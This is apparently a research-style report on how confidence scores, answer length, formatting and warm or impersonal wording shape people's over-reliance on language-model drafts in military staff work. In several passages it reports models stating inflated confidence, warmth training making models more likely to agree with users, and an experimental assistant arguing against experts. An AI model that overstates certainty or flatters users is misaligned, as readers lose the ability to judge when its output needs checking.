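Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its repeated answers had been right. The trained model almost always stated either 95% or 5%, but it was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. Despite this poor calibration, its AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. The training also substantially lowered the share of trivia questions it answered correctly, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The result was exploratory, because the version of the experiment planned in advance had failed when its training examples contained almost no cases of low confidence.

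Repairs can improve calibration without making the confidence score much more useful. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two small models to a limited set of internal components. On one set of factual questions, overriding ten components in one model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.57 to 0.018. A gentler adjustment left a higher ECE, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so this suggests that the setting with the lowest ECE separated them less well. Such repairs also require access to a model's internals, which users of a hosted commercial model do not have.

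### Commitment and difficulty

If a model's stated confidence measured its chance of being right, it should predict correctness at least as well as it predicts anything else. Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, tested this in two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no instructions about the second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again and either committed to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or abstained with "I don't know".

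In four models without a reasoning stage, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later abstain than of whether its answer was correct. On a scale with verbal labels, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for abstention than for correctness, depending on the model and the questions. Token probabilities showed little or no such gap in most cases, and they predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

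Stated confidence may predict abstention better than correctness simply because models abstain whenever their confidence is low, even if that confidence reflects only evidence about the answer. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Four reasoning models showed the same split between commitment and correctness. An officer who sees a stated 95% beside a movement time could therefore infer mainly that the model would probably keep that answer if asked again. This is some evidence that the time is correct, since the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but it is weaker than the officer might assume from the figure.

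Models' stated confidence also varies too little with question difficulty. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence came from hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. On easy science and reading questions, most models were underconfident.

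Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test in which only difficulty changed. Models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, when the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long found this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

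The five reasoning models did much better on this test than the six others, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150, so newer models may have less of the problem. But the wording of the life-table questions shows how hard they are ("within one year" is harder than "within 20"), which is often not true of staff questions. Extracting a start time looks equally easy whether the order contains one start time or three that differ by unit. The hard-easy effect also limits how far a staff can trust a test on routine material, since scores that look well calibrated, or even too low, on simple extraction may be badly inflated on a complex scheme of movement.

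### One score, step scores or shaded words

Confidence displays predate language models. Aviation researchers in the 2000s tested displays whose confidence level changed during a simulated flight. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments from before language models in which numerical confidence improved people's task performance or the calibration of their trust. Aids of that period typically gave one classification with one probability. A paragraph of an order drafted by a language model contains many claims, so the designer must decide whether to score the whole answer, each step or each word.

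*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared these choices. The researchers recruited 192 people in the United States with prior experience of language models and no medical occupation, nearly all of them graduates, and divided them into four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Links and a web search panel were available for checking. One group saw no scores, and the other three saw different displays:

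- A single bar showed the uncertainty that the model stated for the whole answer.
- A diagram broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty.
- Red shading marked uncertain words, based on token probabilities, and participants could set the level at which the shading appeared.

The researchers did not correct the scores for overconfidence, because they wanted to show what current models produce.

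| Display | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One overall score | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Step scores | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so participants did not get better at telling them apart. The researchers suggest that cues on individual words reassure readers locally. Readers may take the unshaded words as endorsed, much as they take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, and others called it "visual noise".

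By the break-even rule, the figures in the table imply that this general increase in acceptance would produce more correct decisions whenever the aid is right more than about half the time. But any display that made people accept more advice would do the same, and the shading was supposed to help them find errors. A staff worried about a few dangerous mistakes in an otherwise sound order would be more likely to accept those mistakes with the shading than without it.

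Step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw the scores clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), while the group without scores showed no significant difference. This better targeting did not produce more correct answers. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an officer who studies the model's account of its reasoning without opening the order from division.

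Like the step scores, the overall score significantly lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, but it had no significant effect on agreement or checking. In the table, people shown the overall score seem to have accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which would be a loss however accurate the AI was. However, the experiment found no significant difference between displays in how agreement depended on whether the AI was right. No display significantly changed accuracy or the time participants took.

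The displays differed in how they produced scores and in their level of detail. The researchers defend this as realistic, but it means the effect of shading may come from token probabilities, the red colour or the focus on words. The participants also lacked the knowledge to judge medical sources. One described checking carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the answers right. Staff officers are better placed to check, so a display that prompted checking might do more good in a headquarters than it did in this study.

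The choice of what to highlight also seems to matter. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers finished faster when software highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. A prediction of the user's next action is more useful to highlight than an improbable word. In a question-answering experiment by Do and colleagues, highlighting based on factuality made answers easier to validate and raised trust. In a third experiment, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

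### False confidence on display

A factuality indicator is an interface feature meant to help readers judge whether an answer is true, such as a confidence label or a list of sources. Warren and colleagues tested several of them on 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The researchers assigned high or low confidence to the answer regardless of whether it was right or wrong. Some participants saw a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, or a sentence about how much sources agreed. Others saw only source icons or no indicator.

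Participants rated the accuracy of answers shown with a made-up confidence level at 3.77 out of 5 when the level was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also received 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the confidence level influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, which means a high level made wrong answers look more accurate. Both effects were small, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no confidence indicator.

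Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect. High confidence in a wrong answer reduced trust especially sharply, and this effect was larger than that of low confidence in a right answer. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. That conclusion is harder to apply to a military staff, because the experiment measured opinions about a chatbot, not whether people used its advice. An overly cautious indicator may protect the aid's reputation but lead officers to discard good advice.

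People interpret confidence scores differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample was too small to show how common each interpretation is, and three participants were under 18. But an officer who reads 85% as "already verified" will skip a check that another officer, reading it as a 15% chance of error, would make. A headquarters can at least tell officers which meaning is intended by printing it beside the number.

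### Explaining the doubt

A display can also describe what may be wrong with an answer. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *U-Lens*, a system that turns a long answer into a ranked list of doubtful points, with an explanation of each possible error and a suggestion for how to check it. In a test, 18 students in Beijing worked with two long answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could make up to five checks on each answer and then wrote a note for the person taking over.

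With the simple labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on points that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29, and raters scored their handover notes higher, at 3.59 out of 5 compared with 2.75. Participants correctly judged 72.5% of the points they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

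This experiment comes closest of these to staff work, because participants had a long text, little time to check it and a successor to brief. It is also small, and U-Lens differed from the labels in its ranking, explanations and suggested checks, so something other than the explanations may have helped. Several participants worried about errors that the system had missed. One said of an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The count of wasted checks does not capture this risk, since it includes only points that participants chose to examine. In a real order, if a ranked list omitted a false boundary between two units, that error could be harder to find than it would be without the list.

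An explanation of why an output is uncertain can itself be wrong. Sun (2026) warns in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its output, and may then give users unjustified confidence. A fluent reason for doubting or trusting an output needs to be checked against the source, like any other generated text.

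### Options when calibration is poor

A headquarters that knows its scores are poorly calibrated can replace them with coarse bands such as low, medium and high, which removes some false precision. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from models without a reasoning stage were multiples of five, so a difference between 85% and 90% may mean little. Bands also make it easier to set rules, for example that someone must check every "low" item against the source. But grouping scores adds no information. If a model gives near-maximum scores to almost everything, as Gemma 3 4B did, nearly every error will fall in the "high" band. And if the bands mark too many sentences, readers still have to decide where to start, as participants in the U-Lens experiment said of the simple labels.

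Testing the scores on the unit's own tasks takes more work but gives a better answer. Like VOCAL, the method for interpreting a model's hedges, it requires a collection of model statements checked against real orders, here with the score recorded beside each result. This would show whether the scores separate right statements from wrong ones. If they do, the staff can relabel them to match actual accuracy. Otherwise, the staff can stop displaying them. The results will be rough, since the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way if 25 of 50 statements in a score band are right. Because of the hard-easy effect, the test must include hard statements as well as routine ones. Forecasts and courses of action cannot be tested this way because they have no known correct answer.

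A track record replaces the model's confidence with a count of past results, such as "43 of 50 movement times correct in the last exercise". The count is easy to understand and clearly does not mean that the software has checked this particular time. Separate records for each type of statement also help officers decide what to check first, for instance movement times before unit designations. Within one type, however, a track record has the same weakness as Aid A after rescaling, because every movement time gets the same 86%. A good record from easy exercises may also encourage officers to stop checking in a harder operation. Military researchers have tested a related idea in combat identification by telling soldiers how reliable an automated identifier is.

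Showing no score needs no upkeep and avoids lending false confidence to wrong answers. In the medical experiment, people without scores did no worse than those with them, and they checked links more often than people with step scores. But without scores, readers may judge answers by how fluent they sound, and a headquarters with a score as good as Aid B's would lose a real saving in checking time. Still, leaving scores off the page is probably the safest default for a staff that has not yet tested them. The software can keep recording them in the background so the staff can test them later.

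## Answer length, bottom line up front and plain formatting

Even without a confidence score, readers can see how long an answer is and whether it has headings, bullets or bold type. Software can make a wrong answer as long and as heavily formatted as a right one. A headquarters could therefore set its models to write short, plain drafts, which US Army writing rules already require of human authors. But cutting a draft too much may remove the reasons or the caveat that would have helped an officer find an error.

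### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants.

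In the first experiment, participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. They would probably overestimate it by less with an ordinary mix of questions. The researchers chose these questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-4o mini got only 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a wider sample.

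The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Bare answers gave no reasons and had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long explanations. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers treated length as a sign of accuracy.

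Expressed confidence also had a strong effect: "I am not sure" produced much more doubt than "I am sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording followed its internal confidence. They used only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

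| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration error (ECE), model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

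Matched wording improved readers' calibration and discrimination for all three models. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, still better than with default explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to produce the different wordings, and the results were similar.

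Participants' decisions did not improve, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they did not know enough to replace it with a better one. An officer who has the order from division might know enough to do so.

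Prompting a model to sound doubtful can also produce bad reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together in a collision have the same velocity. When prompted for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, the model gave an irrelevant reason and then named a wrong option as correct.

### How short is too short

A small experiment suggests that length does more than inflate confidence, so the shortest draft may not be the safest. For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 people from fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration, most of whom regularly did analysis or made decisions at work. The participants judged GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers planted an error in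 the conclusion and left the analysis intact.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 71.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 81.1% |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) | 79.5% |

Medium answers did best in both columns, so there was no trade-off between catching errors and accepting good advice. If the aid is right 80% of the time, these estimates imply about 62 correct judgments per 100 with short answers, 76 with medium and 70 with long.

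These numbers are too uncertain to base a word limit on. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length instead of writing each answer at three lengths. With only seven wrong answers, each group had just over two on average, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the advantage of medium answers. The "short" answers here were also longer than the short explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

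Still, the participants' comments suggest that an answer might be too short. Many noticed that a conclusion contradicted the analysis above it, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Readers can notice such a contradiction only if the answer includes enough of the reasoning.

### Why models write long, formatted answers

People tend to choose longer answers when they compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separated the effect of style from the strength of the models by adding a style term to the formula that ranks them:

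P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γd)

Here β is a model's strength, d is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and γ is how much that feature influences votes. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Length had a larger effect than headings, bold type or lists. When the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

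Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found the same preference for longer answers among users of its own chat application, 89% of whom had a college degree. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured richer formatting and slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful work. Both analyses are observational, and some of the longer answers were presumably better.

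In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A staff may therefore undervalue a correct but plain draft, and a headquarters that picks a format by asking officers which draft they prefer could choose the padded one.

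Training can strengthen a mild preference for formatting and make models use it more often. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied how reward models, which score answers during training, acquire such preferences. They took training data without bold type or lists and added examples in which the formatted answer was always preferred. When these made up just 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%, and for lists from 51% to 77.5%, where 50% means no preference. Language models trained with such reward models used bold type and lists more often. Their use of formatting increased even when the reward model's training data contained no formatted examples.

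Replacing human raters with a language model does not solve the problem. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.8% of the time, counting ties as half. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) likewise found that language models used as judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety.

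*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) points to another possible cause besides raters' preferences. Much of the training text comes from websites that use Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type, and developers who select high-quality text also tend to select text formatted this way. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that formatting also differs between models. ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold and add headings, while Claude used simpler lists. Bold type in a draft order may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the importance of the words.

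Ibrahim and colleagues argue that structured answers can seem more authoritative because they imitate expert writing. That is a plausible reason to remove decorative formatting, but the studies of votes and ratings measured what people and models preferred, not whether bullets or bold type made errors harder to catch.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a layout that linked the claims in a model's answers to evidence, using questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this layout than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Several edited little because time was short, which could easily happen in a headquarters too.

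Some formatting helps readers check an answer. A table of start times by unit is probably easier to compare with the order from division than a paragraph with the same times. A sensible rule for a staff would be to keep formatting that helps a reader find or compare facts and remove the rest.

### The bottom-line-up-front rule

Army Regulation 25-50, *Preparing and Managing Correspondence*, sets the US Army's rules for correspondence. *Writing with Clarity*, an Army lesson on these rules, tells writers to state the purpose and main point first and to use the fewest words that will do. A reader should be able to understand the text in a single rapid reading.

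*NCO Primary Leadership Subjects*, an Army course for noncommissioned officers, lists saving time for writers and readers as the primary advantage of this style, and adds that it highlights important information and reduces information overload. The Army War College's *USAF Writing Course* says writers need the rule because they tend to present facts in the order they learned them, so the reader has to follow clues as in a mystery story. The course tells them to put "answers before explanations, conclusions before discussions".

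The advice to put the bottom line up front assumes that the writer has already worked through the evidence, which may not be true of a language model. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has written an answer, it produces the explanation that best fits that answer, and so sounds more certain than it should. If that is right, telling a model to write its conclusion first could produce a justification instead of an analysis. Models that reason before they answer partly avoid this problem. With other models, a developer could have the model write the analysis first and then move the conclusion to the top.

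The rule also requires brevity, but models often put the bottom line up front and then add padding. Friedman and colleagues observe that many models give an answer, explain it and then repeat it.

### Two predictions for machine drafts

Short drafts that open with the conclusion may reduce over-trust because they remove text that raises confidence without helping readers judge the answer, and because they leave more time for checking. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports the first reason, since bare answers made readers less confident but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It does not show that officers would use the time saved to check the answer.

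Opening with the conclusion could instead increase overreliance. The officer sees the advice before forming a view, which could cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one meets. The officer may then read the evidence as support for a decision already made. Neither length experiment tests this, because neither varied the order. Steyvers and colleagues' modified explanations opened with the answer, while Friedman and colleagues' ended with it.

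Having officers record their own judgment before they see the draft would address anchoring more directly than moving the draft's conclusion to the end, which would not necessarily help. Participants in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues often deferred to a wrong conclusion even after reading sound analysis that contradicted it.

Short drafts can also lose caveats, and readers tend to treat a conclusion stated without its conditions as a confident one. The risk is greatest in the opening line, which a busy officer is most likely to read or copy into a brief for the commander.

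### A crossing site in three versions

Suppose that a model drafts this paragraph for an intelligence section:

> Based on available reporting, the enemy is most likely to cross the river at Site B. The road on the far bank is paved and can carry heavy vehicles, the banks are low enough for a rapid crossing, and enemy reconnaissance was active in the area on Monday. The ford's depth was last measured nine days ago, before the recent rain, but the terrain and enemy activity are still highly consistent with a crossing there. The staff should prioritise Site B for surveillance.

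The most important problem is in the sixth sentence. If the rain has made the ford too deep for vehicles, the enemy will probably cross somewhere else. The sentence mentions the old measurement and then plays it down.

A plain rewrite keeps the facts and puts the recommendation first:

> The staff should watch Site B first, because the enemy will most likely cross there. The far-bank road can carry heavy vehicles, the banks are low, and enemy reconnaissance was active nearby on Monday. The ford's depth was last measured nine days ago, before the rain.

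A third version moves the main uncertainty into the first line:

> The staff should watch Site B first, because the enemy will most likely cross there, unless the recent rain has made the ford too deep. The last depth measurement is nine days old and predates the rain. The far-bank road can carry heavy vehicles, the banks are low, and enemy reconnaissance was active nearby on Monday.

The versions have 117, 49 and 56 words. At 240 words a minute, the third takes about 15 seconds less to read than the first. Over forty such paragraphs, that would save about ten minutes, enough time to ask an engineer unit about the ford.

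The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives some reason to expect readers to be less confident in the plain rewrite than in the padded paragraph. However, the long explanations in that experiment had more content as well as more words, and the readers were civilians judging quiz answers. The results from Friedman and colleagues are a weak reason not to cut the rewrite to its first sentence, which would remove the evidence and the warning about the ford.

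The case for the third version over the second is mostly inference. Steyvers and colleagues found that opening words expressing doubt improved readers' judgment when the doubt matched the model's confidence, but they did not compare a caveat at the beginning with the same caveat at the end. The clearest advantage of the third version is that anyone who copies only its first sentence also copies the warning, which tells the officer what to check.

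The third version could do harm if the model puts the wrong uncertainty first. Suppose the ford is still shallow but the paved road leads to Site C. An officer who sees the warning about the rain may check the river and assume the rest is correct, much as some users of U-Lens ignored sentences the system had not marked. The opening caveat should therefore come from a specific gap in the reporting, such as the date of a measurement, rather than from an instruction to sound less certain.

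To test whether an opening caveat helps officers catch errors, a headquarters could plant errors in similar paragraphs, some in the item the caveat flags and some elsewhere. If officers catch more of the flagged errors but fewer of the others, the caveat is only redirecting their attention, and its value depends on how often the model flags the item that is wrong.

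## Terse, impersonal output styles

Even a short answer can sound like a colleague's. "Happy to help! I've checked the order, and I think 2nd Battalion crosses at 0400" includes a friendly offer, a claim to have checked the order and a claim to think. An impersonal style would reduce it to "2nd Battalion crosses at 0400", in the hope that officers will treat the line as software output and check it. But this also removes "I think", the only sign of doubt.

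### What makes text seem human

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people in the United States to mark what seemed human in text from language models and then rewrite the text to seem less human. Two people judged each of 700 examples. At least one of them saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of the examples, social skills in 42%, thought in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%.

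The researchers sorted these rewrites, along with proposals from earlier papers, into 28 types of edit. Participants almost always removed "I" when they noticed it. They also cut greetings, apologies, empathy, compliments and questions about the user's views. Some made the text deliberately stilted, for example by changing "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." There is little evidence on how well such edits work. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human, and such tests do not measure reliance.

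Commercial models don't write in a terse, impersonal style by default. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), models reinforced users' view of them as human-like more often than they challenged it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns most often. Requests for moral advice are very different from staff work, but a headquarters that wants impersonal answers will probably have to instruct the model to give them.

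### The proposed route to over-trust

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that human-like conversation affects how competent and trustworthy users think a model is, and how far they think it shares their aims. A reader who thinks the aid is competent will expect fewer errors, and one who also thinks it means well may assume it would have mentioned any problem. Either reader then has less reason to open the order from division and check. An impersonal style is meant to prevent this by keeping the aid from seeming like a person to trust.

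An impersonal style does not remove citations, structured answers or assertive phrasing, which also make a model seem expert. A draft order in the correct format has no greetings to remove, but it still looks like the work of a trained officer. The style may therefore change the planner's chat with the model much more than the document the commander reads.

### Greetings and reliance on the same words

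Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, adapted their trivia game to test whether a friendly manner changes reliance. Fifty participants played with two agents that used the same expressions of confidence and doubt, but one agent began half of its replies with a greeting. As before, participants saw only the opening words of each reply, not the answer. They gained points for relying on an agent when it was right and lost points for relying on it when it was wrong.

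| Greeting | Change in perceived warmth (%) | Change in perceived competence (%) | Change in reliance (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2 | +7.3 | +2.9 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8 | +15.3 | +2.5 |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8 | +10.4 | +1.1 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Average of all five greetings | +33.2 | +8.1 | +1.7 |

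Greetings made the agent seem much warmer and somewhat more competent, but hardly changed how often people relied on it. If the last column is in percentage points, adding a greeting to 1,000 replies would lead people to rely on about 17 more of them.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, saying that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure compares groups of participants who perceived the agent differently, not replies with and without a greeting. Participants rated the agents after playing, so some may have rated an agent as competent because they had relied on it.

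A second experiment suggests that perceived competence does not fully explain reliance. Two agents used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. Participants rated the doubtful agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5 versus 3.35) but relied on it more often when it used the moderate phrases (57.4% of the time versus 52.4%). They seem to have judged each phrase against the agent's usual tone.

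Reliance also varied by subject. In a third experiment, people relied on moderately confident phrases 59.8% of the time for algebra questions and 49.6% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine good at calculation. If so, officers may be especially willing to accept a calculated movement time, which was one of the things models got wrong in the exercise at Fort Polk. A more mechanical style could strengthen that belief.

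### Warm and neutral chatbots

Researchers can count how many errors people accept only by showing them the answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with answers from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, three right and three wrong. One group saw neutral answers, while the other saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

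The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). Someone who accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large (0.66, p = 0.057), although the researchers present the first result as an effect on overreliance. Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with any answer, in which case a neutral style would also lead them to reject some good advice. The warm style had no significant effect on how many questions participants answered correctly or on whether they checked.

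Whether participants checked answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, while 63 never did. A headquarters may therefore gain more from a firm rule about checking than from a change of tone. The experiment didn't test a truly mechanical style, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

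The same researchers got a different result when the chatbot argued against experts. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional flood-barrier project and decided whether to approve the risk budget that experts recommended. They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant always made the same arguments, but some versions added greetings, praise and emojis, and some related the explanation to the participant's work or hobbies.

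The plain version, with neither addition, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. But decisions barely differed. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The scenario had no correct answer, so these figures measure the assistant's influence, not overreliance.

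The researchers suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, while praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. They tested neither explanation, and the warm answers were also easier to read, which makes the cause harder to identify. In a headquarters, the closest equivalent would be a model that disputes the intelligence section's estimate, where a plain tone might give its objections more weight.

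The two experiments do not show that a neutral style reliably improves decisions. But earlier research cited by Yazan and colleagues gives a separate reason not to train a model to be warm. Such training made models less accurate and more likely to agree with users.

### What people say about trust

Other studies asked people how much they trusted a system without measuring whether they accepted its errors. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) showed 2,165 US adults answers that began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording had no overall effect on how human, trustworthy or accurate the system seemed, or on whether people said they would check the answer. With "I", participants rated answers about medication as more accurate and answers about careers as less accurate.

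One experiment added a computer-generated voice to the text in half of its conditions, which raised ratings of both accuracy and human-likeness. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of voice and the word "I" among 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research, which lists the study among its publications, the voice again had a consistent effect and "I" did not.

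Describing a product in less human terms may not help much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found no overall difference in trust among 954 people who read human-like or dehumanised descriptions of fictitious systems. Warmth seems to matter more. It affected every perception measured in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), including trust and usefulness. On this evidence, turning off spoken answers or removing praise is a better first step than banning "I".

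### Losing the doubt along with the pronoun

Banning "I" could do harm, because first-person hedges seem to make people more careful. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, they seemed to reduce agreement more than impersonal hedges did, though the evidence was thin. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) notes that first-person hedges also lowered people's confidence in the answer and their willingness to act on it, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. Ratings of the system's competence did not change.

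Instructions to make text sound less human can lead to the removal of expressions of doubt, even if the instructions don't mention them. In the rewriting study by Cheng and colleagues, participants saw "maybe", and even a numerical confidence score, as signs of thought. One text named three dog breeds, each with a "maybe" or "probably", and the rewrite stated without hedging that all three were popular pets in the United Kingdom. Participants added hedges to some opinions but tended to remove them from statements that looked factual. This is a problem for a staff officer, who needs to know when a factual statement is doubtful.

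Participants also saw mistakes as human-like, which the researchers link to automation bias. A reader who expects machines not to make mistakes might trust a wrong crossing time more when it looks like a database entry.

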